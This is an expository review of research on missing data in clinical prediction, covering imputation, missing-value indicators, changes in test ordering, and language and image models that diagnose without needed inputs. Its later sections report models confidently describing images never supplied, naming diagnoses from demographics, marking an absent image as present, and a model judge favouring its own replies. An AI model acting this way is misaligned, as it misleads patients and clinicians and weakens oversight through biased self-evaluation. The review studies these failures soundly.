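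*The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) compared simple methods on two standard non-medical datasets, one on income and one on credit. Discarding incomplete records gave the fairest results on average. Filling gaps with the most common value, or with values from the most similar people, gave the least fair results. Fairness was lowest when the most common value was used to fill gaps that were completely random, so filling gaps can make results less fair even when the gaps are unrelated to group membership.

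Those results apply only partly to diagnosis. A deployed model that discarded incomplete records would give no prediction for some patients, mostly people with little access to care. Demographic parity, one of the study's fairness measures, requires that groups receive favourable decisions equally often. That is a poor goal for a diagnostic model when the disease really is more common in one group.

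The most direct medical evidence comes from a doctoral thesis, *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (Teeple, 2023), which tested several ways of handling missing data in a palliative-care model. None eliminated the existing racial disparities in the model's predictions. Using indicators that flag missing values produced the largest disparities, which would have directed more palliative-care resources to white patients. The study covered a single site, so other hospitals may see a different pattern.

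An indicator that a test result is missing could widen disparities because results can be missing for different reasons. Suppose 900 untested patients belong to a group whose doctors saw no need for the test, and 2% of them have the disease. Another 100 belong to a group that has trouble getting tested, and 10% of them have it. A model with one indicator and no information about access would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 2.8%, which is slightly too high for the first group and less than a third of the true risk for the second. The model is still well calibrated for untested patients as a whole, and the indicator improves its overall predictions if tested patients have a different risk.

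Imputation models can be unfair simply because their training data includes few patients from a group. *Mission imputable*, a study of infectious-disease models, warns that this can lead to inequitable decisions and recommends checking imputed data for bias. It treats imputation as a way to make a dataset more representative, not as a replacement for collecting the data.

### Comparing AUROC between groups

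Even deciding which group a model serves worse can be difficult. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. Their data covered 24,040 patients in Michigan, about 5% of them Black. Black patients had more gaps in their survey answers. For example, 22% lacked a stress score, compared with 15% of white patients, and 16% lacked a pain score, compared with 11%. Despite these gaps, the model's AUROC was higher for Black patients (0.93) than for white patients (0.86).

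The researchers then matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two white patients who had similar characteristics. The AUROC for the matched white patients was 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. A second opioid model showed a similar pattern, although the difference there was not significant even before matching. The Black patients' higher AUROC was partly due to their wider variation in predicted risk, illnesses and social disadvantage, because people whose risks are far apart are easier to rank.

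Matching closed only part of the gap, and the loss of significance may be partly due to the smaller number of white patients in the comparison. The study also did not isolate the effect of missing data, so it cannot show that the missing survey data were harmless. At a fixed threshold, the model had a higher false-alarm rate among Black patients than among white patients, even though its AUROC was higher for Black patients.

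## What happens when doctors change which tests they order

Doctors order many tests because they are worried about a patient, so a test in the record often reflects their suspicion. A model that uses gaps as information, for example through missing-value indicators or default branches, benefits from that suspicion, but its predictions then depend on how doctors order tests as well as on how ill the patients are. Ordering habits can change after developers finish the model, and the model's own output may be one cause.

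### What an ordered test reveals

Sicker patients have far more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 anaesthesia patients at an academic medical centre and its affiliated hospitals. Patients with a severe, life-threatening disease (class 4 on the scale anaesthetists use to rate health) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1).

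Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how well the presence of a laboratory test in a patient's record predicts survival three years later. They used the records of 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 kinds of test, the presence of the test was associated with survival, whatever the result and after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die. For the other 22, which include cholesterol tests, they were less likely to die, because doctors typically order such tests at routine check-ups. A missing result can therefore indicate higher or lower risk, depending on the test.

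The researchers also compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Each model used a single kind of test with age, sex and race, so timing would probably add less to a model that already had diagnoses and vital signs.

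In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks without test results, using data from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The data covered demographics, facts known at admission and the hospital's charges for the first day. The charges show that a patient had a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but not the result. The AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Published models that used full records, including test results, vital signs and notes, had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77 for the same outcomes.

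A model that does no better than these networks may only reflect what doctors already suspect, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues want developers to beat scores like these before claiming that a model can guide individual decisions. The comparison is rough because the published models came from just two hospitals. It is also unknown how much test orders alone contribute, because the charges include drugs and procedures, and demographics and admission details alone accounted for most of the networks' performance.

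The same pattern appears in later records from Duke University Hospital, which Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*. Of the patients who died on a general ward or moved from one to intensive care, 53% had a measurement of arterial pH (the acidity of blood from an artery), compared with 12% of the other patients. For lactate, the figures were 40% and 14%.

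### Sepsis alerts before doctors act

A model that relies on doctors' suspicions should do worse before the doctors suspect anything. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. The model is a logistic regression that included antibiotics among its predictors and produced a new score every 20 minutes. They examined 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

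| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases the model flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance, so it would have given them little help with cases they had not yet recognized.

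Some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 has causes other than the missing orders. Records are shorter at that stage, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. They represented each stay by its highest score before the cut-off, which may have lowered both models' results further, because patients whose doctors acted early had fewer scores to choose from. The Epic model's AUROC still fell more than the comparison model's, which fits the researchers' view that the Epic model depended partly on clinical suspicion.

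A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had studied the same model with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. The model could benefit patients even if it mostly flags cases that clinicians already suspect, for example by prompting a busy team to act.

### How a change in testing misleads a model

Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain, and their records are alike except for the troponin test. Doctors test 400, of whom 90 are having a heart attack. They judge the other 600 to be at low risk and do not test them, but follow-up shows that 10 of these were also having a heart attack. A model that uses the absence of a test as a predictor learns a risk of 10/600, or 1.7%, for untested patients, while a model that ignores it gives them the overall rate of 10%.

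The hospital then stops testing half of the patients it would once have tested, to save money. If these 200 people have the same rate of heart attacks as the 200 who still get the test, 45 of them are having one. The untested group grows to 800 people, 55 of whom are having heart attacks.

| Situation | Patients without a result | Heart attacks among them | Actual risk | Model that uses the gap | Model that ignores the gap |
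|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original habits | 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Staff drop half the tests | 800 | 55 | 6.9% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Model runs before any test | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1.7% | 10% |

After the change, the model that uses the missing test as a predictor expects about 13 heart attacks among untested patients, but 55 occur. A hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 2% would have sent home 10 people with heart attacks before the change and would send home 55 after it. Staff can't detect the error from an individual record, because a patient who went untested due to cost-cutting looks the same as one whom a doctor judged to be safe.

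If the hospital applied the same 2% rule to the model that ignores the gap, it would send nobody home, so under the original habits it would keep 600 people to catch 10 heart attacks. This model's prediction for untested patients is 8.3 percentage points too high at first and 3.1 points too high after the change, while the other model's goes from exactly right to 5.2 points too low. The two errors are equal when staff drop 150 of the 400 tests, so the model that uses the gap is more accurate if they drop fewer, although underestimating the risk of a heart attack is usually the more dangerous mistake. Its underestimate would also be smaller if staff dropped the tests of the least worrying patients first.

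The situation in the last row of the table can arise even if doctors order the same tests as before. If the software calculates risk as soon as patients arrive, nobody has a troponin result yet, so the model gives all 1,000 people the low risk it learned for patients whom doctors had decided not to test. Developers can avoid this by training the model only on information that had been recorded by the point in a patient's visit when it will make its prediction.

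Filling in the missing troponin values may not help either. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) analyses what happens when developers fit a model to tested patients and then use those patients' results to estimate the values of untested ones. One example is the Kidney Failure Risk Equation. Its shorter version uses age, sex and a routine blood test of kidney function. A longer version adds the amount of the protein albumin in the urine, which doctors often measure only when they see a reason to.

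The harm depends on what prompts the test. If doctors decide using only predictors that are already in the model, the results are missing at random and imputation works. If they respond to signs that the model lacks, such as a patient's grey skin, the tested patients are sicker than their other predictors suggest. When the test also carries information about the outcome, the imputed values give untested patients the wrong risk. Averaged over everyone with the same predictors X, the error is

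Imputation bias = Pr(Y | X, tested) − Pr(Y | X)

In the chest-pain example, the risk is 22.5% (90/400) among tested patients and 10% among all patients, so the bias is 12.5 percentage points. The bias comes entirely from the untested patients. Under the original testing habits, their imputed troponin values resemble those of tested patients, so the model gives them an average risk of 22.5% when the actual figure is 1.7%. This error of 20.8 points for 60% of the patients averages 12.5 points across all patients.

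Developers can partly check for this problem. Delord proposes a regression that predicts which patients get the test, first from the model's own predictors and then from other recorded signs of the disease. If the other signs help predict who gets tested, the test results are unlikely to be missing at random. The check cannot detect doctors' reactions to unrecorded signs.

### The dispute over missing indicators

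In *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*, van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020) cautioned developers in all areas of prediction research about using missing values as predictors. Groenwold explained the reasoning the same year in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, where he called the problem "the curse of knowing". A missing cholesterol value is reassuring as long as doctors skip the test in patients who seem healthy. Once doctors learn that the presence of the test affects the prediction, they may change when they order it, and a missing value would then no longer mean what it did in the development data.

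Groenwold illustrated the size of the effect with two simulated datasets of 20,000 patients, one for developing a model and one for using it. The outcome occurred in about 34% of patients and depended on two predictors. One, such as a doctor's unwritten impression, was never recorded. The other was missing for about half of the patients in the development dataset, mostly those at low risk. The c-statistics in the second dataset depended on why values were missing there.

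| Recorded predictor in the second dataset | Model with a missing indicator | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing for the same reasons as before | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Measured in everyone | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Missing in a random half of patients | 0.541 | 0.663 |

While the reasons for missing measurements stayed the same, the model with an indicator ranked patients better than a model with complete data, which scored 0.663. It could do so because the gaps carried information about the unrecorded predictor. When the gaps became random, the model still relied on the indicator and lost most of its ability to rank patients. When everyone was measured, it ranked patients as well as the complete-data model, but its predicted risks were on average about 10 percentage points too high. When nobody was measured, they were about 15 points too low.

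The results for multiple imputation are probably too favourable. Its score with half of the values missing at random equals the score with complete data, even though deleting values loses information. Groenwold used the outcome to fill in missing values and apparently did so in the second dataset too, which no clinic could do for a new patient because the outcome is not yet known. The fall from 0.699 to 0.541 does not depend on this, although any method would lose some accuracy when half of the values are missing at random.

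Supporters of missing indicators reply that gaps in the records improve predictions as long as doctors' testing habits stay the same. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins), the indicator approach generally ranked patients best, was the best calibrated, and took the least time to impute. But changes in clinical practice or policy can alter what the indicators mean, especially over long periods, according to the study.

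Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 105,198 patients at Duke. They compared five ways of handling missing laboratory results in three kinds of model. Filling the gaps with random draws based on the patient's other predictors, which assumes the results are missing at random, did worst in all three. The most accurate kind of model, a neural network that follows each patient over time, worked best with methods that gave missing results a separate signal or category. However, the researchers randomly divided patients from the same hospital and the same three years into training and test groups, so they could not test what happens when ordering habits change.

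Other researchers also overlook this problem. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review, recommends missing indicators but notes that ordering behaviour can affect a model's performance as much as physiology does. None of the ten studies it covers trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones. According to *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, indicators should not be a concern where the development and application settings remain the same. Even a single hospital can fail to meet that condition if its doctors' test ordering changes over time.

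The two sides agree on most of this and differ mainly in how stable they expect doctors' testing habits to be. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* reports that researchers still have no consensus, and that models with indicators need constant monitoring and revision. Groenwold advises considering how doctors will encounter the model. If software reads the record and flags high-risk patients, doctors may not know which inputs it uses, so their habits may not change. A paper score chart lists every predictor, so it is more likely to change what they measure.

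Hospitals can notice some changes in testing before they know patients' diagnoses. In the chest-pain example, the share of patients without a troponin result rises from 60% to 80%, which staff could see within days. But the share would not change if doctors ordered the same number of tests for different reasons.

### A transfusion model without indicators

Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues (2025), in *MIASurviveMTP*, left indicators for missing values out of their model because they expected recording habits to change. The model predicts whether an injured patient who needs a massive transfusion (at least five units of blood within four hours) will die within six hours of arrival. It is meant to help surgeons decide whether to continue the transfusion. The researchers used records of 46,069 patients in an American trauma database, 21.9% of whom died within six hours of arrival. They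 developed separate versions for patients who received at least ten units.

Cobler-Lichter and colleagues consistently found height among the important predictors, although they doubt that it affects survival. Staff are unlikely to measure a critically injured patient accurately, so a missing height probably indicates an emergency. A hospital could remove this signal by changing its software to copy heights from earlier visits or licence records. They warn that a model that relies on such signals may then fail without anyone noticing.

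Even without the indicators, a tree-based model can learn to recognize missing measurements, because the researchers filled them in with the median. They therefore ran separate models in which they replaced missing heights, weights and temperatures with random values. These had the same average and spread as the real values, so the model could not distinguish them from real measurements.

| Patients and time of prediction | AUROC with medians | AUROC with random values |
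|---|---|---|
| At least 5 units, on arrival | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| At least 5 units, after 4 hours | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| At least 10 units, on arrival | 0.858 | 0.814 |
| At least 10 units, after 4 hours | 0.922 | 0.904 |

The losses were larger on arrival, when the models had less other information. The researchers conclude that their models do not rely too heavily on missing data. That conclusion is reasonable for these three measurements, but other predictors kept their median or most common values, which may have given similar clues. Some of the loss may also have occurred because a model that cannot distinguish real heights from random ones learns less from the real ones.

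The experiment shows how well a model can predict when it never had the clue, but not how the median-filled model would perform at a hospital that begins to fill in heights automatically. To test that, researchers would have to run the existing model, without refitting it, on records with realistic heights in place of the missing ones.

### Whether a model changes how much doctors test

A model could lead doctors to order more tests or fewer. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a serious condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor may rule the condition out, but a model that responds to the fact that the test was ordered can still show a high risk, and the doctor may then investigate further to find out why. A low predicted risk could instead persuade a doctor that a test is unnecessary.

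Some models are meant to reduce testing, for instance by predicting which repeat blood tests would show no change. If such a model works, it changes what a missing result means for every other model in the hospital that uses missing results to make predictions. Cost-cutting has a similar effect in the chest-pain example.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedLog, a standard way to record each use of a medical model, and applies it to BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. In the log of 212 patients, BEACON's predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22 hours. It fell even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, and staff at the bedside could not see that the model was failing.

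BEACON also produced 16.5% of its alarms in the first hour after admission, when it had little data. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated as for those who remained stable, so the hospital stopped sending these alarms to doctors.

Laboratory testing increased after BEACON's alarms. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, but patients who set off an alarm tend to be sicker, and doctors might have tested them anyway. If alarms do lead to tests, the model partly determines how recent its own data are. A patient with no alarm would get fewer new results, the existing results would become older, and the predicted risk could fall further. Noori and colleagues found signs of the individual steps in this cycle, but did not show that the whole cycle occurs or that doctors tested less when BEACON raised no alarm.

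*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it to help find polyps. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The doctors may have become less attentive after working with AI, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could also have contributed. All of the patients had a colonoscopy, so the result concerns how often doctors found adenomas during the test, not whether they skipped it.

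None of these studies measured how often doctors leave an assessment incomplete because a model has already given them a probability. The Bern log comes closest, but it covers tests done after alarms, and the main worry is that doctors will cut an assessment short after a reassuring prediction. A trial could measure this directly by randomly assigning doctors to see the prediction before or after they decide which tests to order. Researchers would then compare the questions, examinations and tests each group completed and the diagnoses each group missed.

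## Language and image models that diagnose without the needed information

Risk scores, tree models and the neural networks described above have a fixed list of predictors, so their software can detect that one is missing, even if it then fills in a value. Language models such as GPT-5 accept any text, and vision-language models accept text and images together. A doctor or patient can type a few sentences about an illness, attach a scan and ask for a diagnosis. No list specifies what the message must contain, so the model accepts it with or without a blood pressure reading.

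A language model writes its answer by repeatedly picking a word or part of a word that is likely to follow the text so far. After a question about a chest X-ray, the likely text is a description of one, even if no X-ray was attached. The model can therefore invent a plausible finding where an older model would have used an average or a default branch. Unlike an imputed cholesterol value, which stays inside the calculation, the invented finding appears in the answer, worded like a real observation.

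*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes the problem to training data in which every question comes with the right image. Training therefore never penalizes a model for describing an image that isn't there. When the image is missing, the model answers as if it had imputed one from the question. Xue and colleagues, by contrast, trained their dementia network on records with some inputs hidden.

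### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use "mirage" to mean a model's confident description of an image it was never given. They distinguish this from the more familiar hallucination, such as an invented detail in a description of a real image.

To measure how often mirages occur, the researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from medicine to geography. One asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They submitted the questions without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions commonly used in evaluations, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

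The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. These mirages tend to cause false alarms, unlike older scores that count an unmeasured value as normal, which tend to miss disease.

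### What the benchmark scores show

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They then calculated

Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, with medical benchmarks at the upper end of that range.

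This ratio does not account for lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consists of 430 yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them, it would keep about 71% of its accuracy.

On a microscopy benchmark with five answer options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of questions correctly without images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them. Guessing would have given about 20%, so the text of the questions must have helped. Gemini 3 Pro got 32% right without images and 68.8% with them, so it kept less than half of its accuracy.

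The researchers then trained a small text-only model, a version of Qwen 2.5, on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions held back from training, it outscored every leading image model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used patterns in the wording of the questions and answers, which the training and test questions share, as they come from the same benchmark. A real patient's X-ray does not come with four answer options that hint at the diagnosis, so the model's score is no evidence that it can diagnose patients. The result also weakens any claim that a high score on this test proves an ability to read X-rays.

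Asadi and colleagues also cleaned three benchmarks by removing every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of the questions. The share removed overstates how many questions can be answered from the text alone, because some correct answers were lucky guesses. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions even if the text contained no clues. On the cleaned microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is below chance, probably in part because the cleaning had removed questions it tended to get right.

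GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. The researchers suggest that a model behaves differently when the prompt does not mention that the image is missing, although they did not examine the model's internal workings. The result matters to benchmark builders, who often use such guesses to find questions that a model can answer without the image.

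Accuracy rose when the researchers supplied the images, so these results do not show that models ignore images when they have them. The researchers state that they are not claiming models never use images.

The first experiment matters more for patient safety. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the model may describe a melanoma with no warning that the image is missing. A doctor looking at the photograph would notice, but a patient alone at home may not, and a program that passes the answer to another program would not. The amount of harm depends on how often images get lost and what people do with the answers, neither of which the researchers measured.

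### Diagnoses that follow age, sex and race

A model that is given no image has to base its diagnosis on the rest of the message. *Hearsay* (Vohra, July 2026) tested how much that diagnosis depends on who the patient is. Vohra sent 11,700 queries about a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a "skin mole" to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without an image. The speaker was 32 or 65 years old, a man or a woman, and white, Black or brown, which makes 12 combinations. A thirteenth version gave no personal details. Each model received each version 100 times for each type of image.

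The models differed greatly. Three types of image and 12 kinds of patient gave 36 situations in which a model could respond to personal details.

| Model | Situations with at least one diagnosis | Most frequent diagnosis in any situation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 36 | Sarcoidosis, 77% (X-ray, Black man or woman aged 32) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 36 | Melanoma, 94% (mole, white man aged 65) |
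| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 36 | Sarcoidosis, 3% (X-ray, Black woman aged 32) |

GPT-5.4's brain diagnoses changed with the description of the patient. It usually diagnosed young white women with multiple sclerosis, older women with meningioma (a usually benign tumour) and older white men with glioma, which is often malignant. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every request about a brain MRI and most requests about X-rays. One of its diagnoses of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, included the note "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern".

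Vohra measured each shift using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers contain the same mix and 1 when they have nothing in common:

JSD(P, Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P is the mix of answers without personal details, Q is the mix with them, and H is entropy, which NITROGEN's uncertainty rule also uses. Without personal details, Claude Opus 4.7 refused all 100 requests about a mole, so H(P) is 0. For the 65-year-old white man, it answered melanoma 94 times and refused 6 times, so H(Q) is 0.33. The average of the two mixes is 53% refusals and 47% melanoma, with an entropy of 0.997. The divergence is therefore 0.997 − (0 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.83.

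When Vohra reworded this prompt in three ways, the answers differed from one another by at most 0.08 on the same scale. Changing one noun had a much larger effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which refused all 100 requests from the same man when "skin lesion" replaced "skin mole". The change made little difference to GPT-5.4, which named its usual harmless growth for an older brown woman 65% of the time, compared with 62% before. A safety test that uses only one wording could therefore pass a model that would fail with another wording.

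Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Vohra points out that the experiment cannot separate bias in the training text from accurate knowledge of these rates. Real differences between groups could explain which disease a model names, but they don't justify naming it so often. Most moles are harmless, so even for this man the probability of melanoma is low if the fact that data are missing is not taken into account. The 94% is the share of answers that named melanoma, not a probability that the model stated, but software that stored only the diagnosis would record melanoma 94 times in 100.

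Each answer had separate fields, including one for the diagnosis and one for the reasoning. Of those 94 melanoma answers, 62 included an acknowledgement in the reasoning field that there was no image. A hospital program that read only the diagnosis field would still receive a melanoma diagnosis from these answers, even though a reviewer who read only the reasoning would count them as refusals. Another field recorded whether an image was present, and Claude Opus 4.7 marked it "true" in all 100 cases, so checking that field would not have flagged any of them. None of GPT-5.4's 77 diagnoses for the young Black man included an acknowledgement that the image was missing.

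The setup encouraged these answers. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, and the models had to reply in a required format, although the format allowed them to leave the diagnosis empty. For Claude Opus 4.7, enforcing the format also switched off extended reasoning. The rates therefore do not measure how often a person chatting with one of these models would get an invented diagnosis. They are more relevant to automated systems, where one program may indicate an attachment that never arrives and another may require a completed form.

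### When a partial record is enough

A missing image makes it impossible to say what the image shows, but a missing fact in a written record doesn't always prevent a decision. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, built a test around this difference in February 2026. It uses 16 clinical scores, each of which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold T. Let S_min be the total if every missing item turned out to add as few points as possible, and S_max the total if every one added as many as possible. The record is decidable if

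S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

and undecidable if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

One of the scores is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75 each add one point, and an earlier stroke adds two. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Here are three versions of the record of a 65-year-old man.

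| What the record contains besides his age | Possible total | High risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke and high blood pressure, no diabetes or heart failure | 3 | Yes |
| Stroke | 2 to 5 | Yes |
| None of the other items | 0 to 5 | Cannot tell |

The middle record lacks three of the five items, but none of them could change the answer. (The paper prints this record's range as 3 to 5, which leads to the same decision.) A record is decidable when its same-decision probability is 100%.

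Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases and gave them to eight models, testing each model only on the scores it could explain correctly. The models could answer that the patient met the criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that they could not determine which. With complete records, they were right 93 to 100% of the time. The next table shows how often they were right when information was missing. The cautious prompt told the models to reason step by step, warned that mistakes would have extreme consequences, and asked them to answer only if they were very sure.

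| Model | Decidable, plain prompt | Undecidable, plain prompt | Decidable, cautious prompt | Undecidable, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 11% | 85% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 34% | 97% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 57% | 86% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 57% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 64% | 62% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 32% | 89% | 43% |
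| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 62% | 72% | 69% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer to nearly nine out of ten undecidable cases. Asking it to reason step by step, without any warning, raised its score to 57%, the same as with the cautious prompt, so the warning itself added nothing. With the cautious prompt, Llama 4 Maverick improved on undecidable cases but got worse on decidable ones, which suggests that it simply declined more often. Across models and prompts, better results on one kind of case tended to come with worse results on the other.

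When the models reasoned step by step, they made 125 errors, and in 102 of these they had filled in a missing value with a plausible one. One case involved a 46-year-old man with an inflamed pancreas. The severity score has eight criteria, and meeting three or more means the disease is severe. His record covered only four of the criteria and he met none of them, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the four missing blood results, noted that at least three would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe, and concluded that it was not severe.

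GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition. The recorded items already added up to 7, the lower limit of normal, and the missing item could only add points. GPT-5.2 still answered that it could not determine the result.

Gemini 3 Pro's conclusion may well have been the most probable one, and doctors often act on probabilities below 100%. The benchmark counts conclusions that are only probable as errors, so it tests whether a model identifies what follows with certainty. Still, a doctor who read only "not met" would not learn that the answer depended on four blood tests nobody had reported. The researchers assumed a theoretical human score of 100% and did not test any doctors.

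### Exam questions with a key fact removed

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (January 2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues tested language models on about 2,000 medical exam questions. They had GPT-4.1 mini remove the most informative fact from each question and, in some versions, added an answer option that let the models abstain. The models were open ones from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, as well as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of both. Adding the option to abstain generally made the models more uncertain, and had a larger effect than removing the fact did.

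Annotators then reviewed 49 of the shortened questions and judged that the models should abstain on 38. The Qwen models abstained on 5 of the 38, a recall of 13%. They also abstained on 2 questions that the annotators thought a clinician could answer.

With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%, and the estimate covers only one family of models. The prompt also discouraged abstention by stating that one option was correct and asking the models to try their best to select it. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering made them abstain slightly less often.

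In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested older models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, on 500 exam questions. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 19%. But GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%. It did so on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral-7B.

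In this experiment, the patient's details were still complete and sufficient, and only the right answer was missing from the list, so the new option was not strictly true. The same problem affects the researchers' finding that warnings about incomplete details hardly lowered the models' confidence. The researchers had not removed any details, and accuracy stayed about the same, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

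### How the choice of judge changes the result

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a written reply can't simply be marked right or wrong, so researchers often have another language model judge whether it is suitably cautious. Afrasyab (2026) examined the consequences of this in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reply. All four models then judged every reply. A good reply would point out the missing information, ask for it or express doubt. The table shows how often the models instead gave a confident, definite answer. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 exam questions, in which he removed the description of the patient and offered "not enough information" as an option.

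| Model | Overconfident replies, judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by the three models from other companies | Exam questions answered without the patient's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest rate of overconfidence when it judged its own replies, but the other three judges put its rate at more than twice as high. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models. After Afrasyab adjusted for this leniency, GPT-5.5 still favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, but the sample was too small to confirm this effect for GPT-5.5 alone.

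Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One found 52% suitably cautious and the other 70%, while the figures for the four models acting as judges ranged from 66% to 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four models approved. The clinicians also disagreed on 13 replies, so there is no single standard for deciding which judge was right.

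Afrasyab examined 33 of the automatically shortened messages and found that 24 broke off mid-word and 14 were still answerable. When he kept only clinical questions that really lacked necessary information, the judges' rates of overconfidence were similar and the gap between judges and clinicians was wider.

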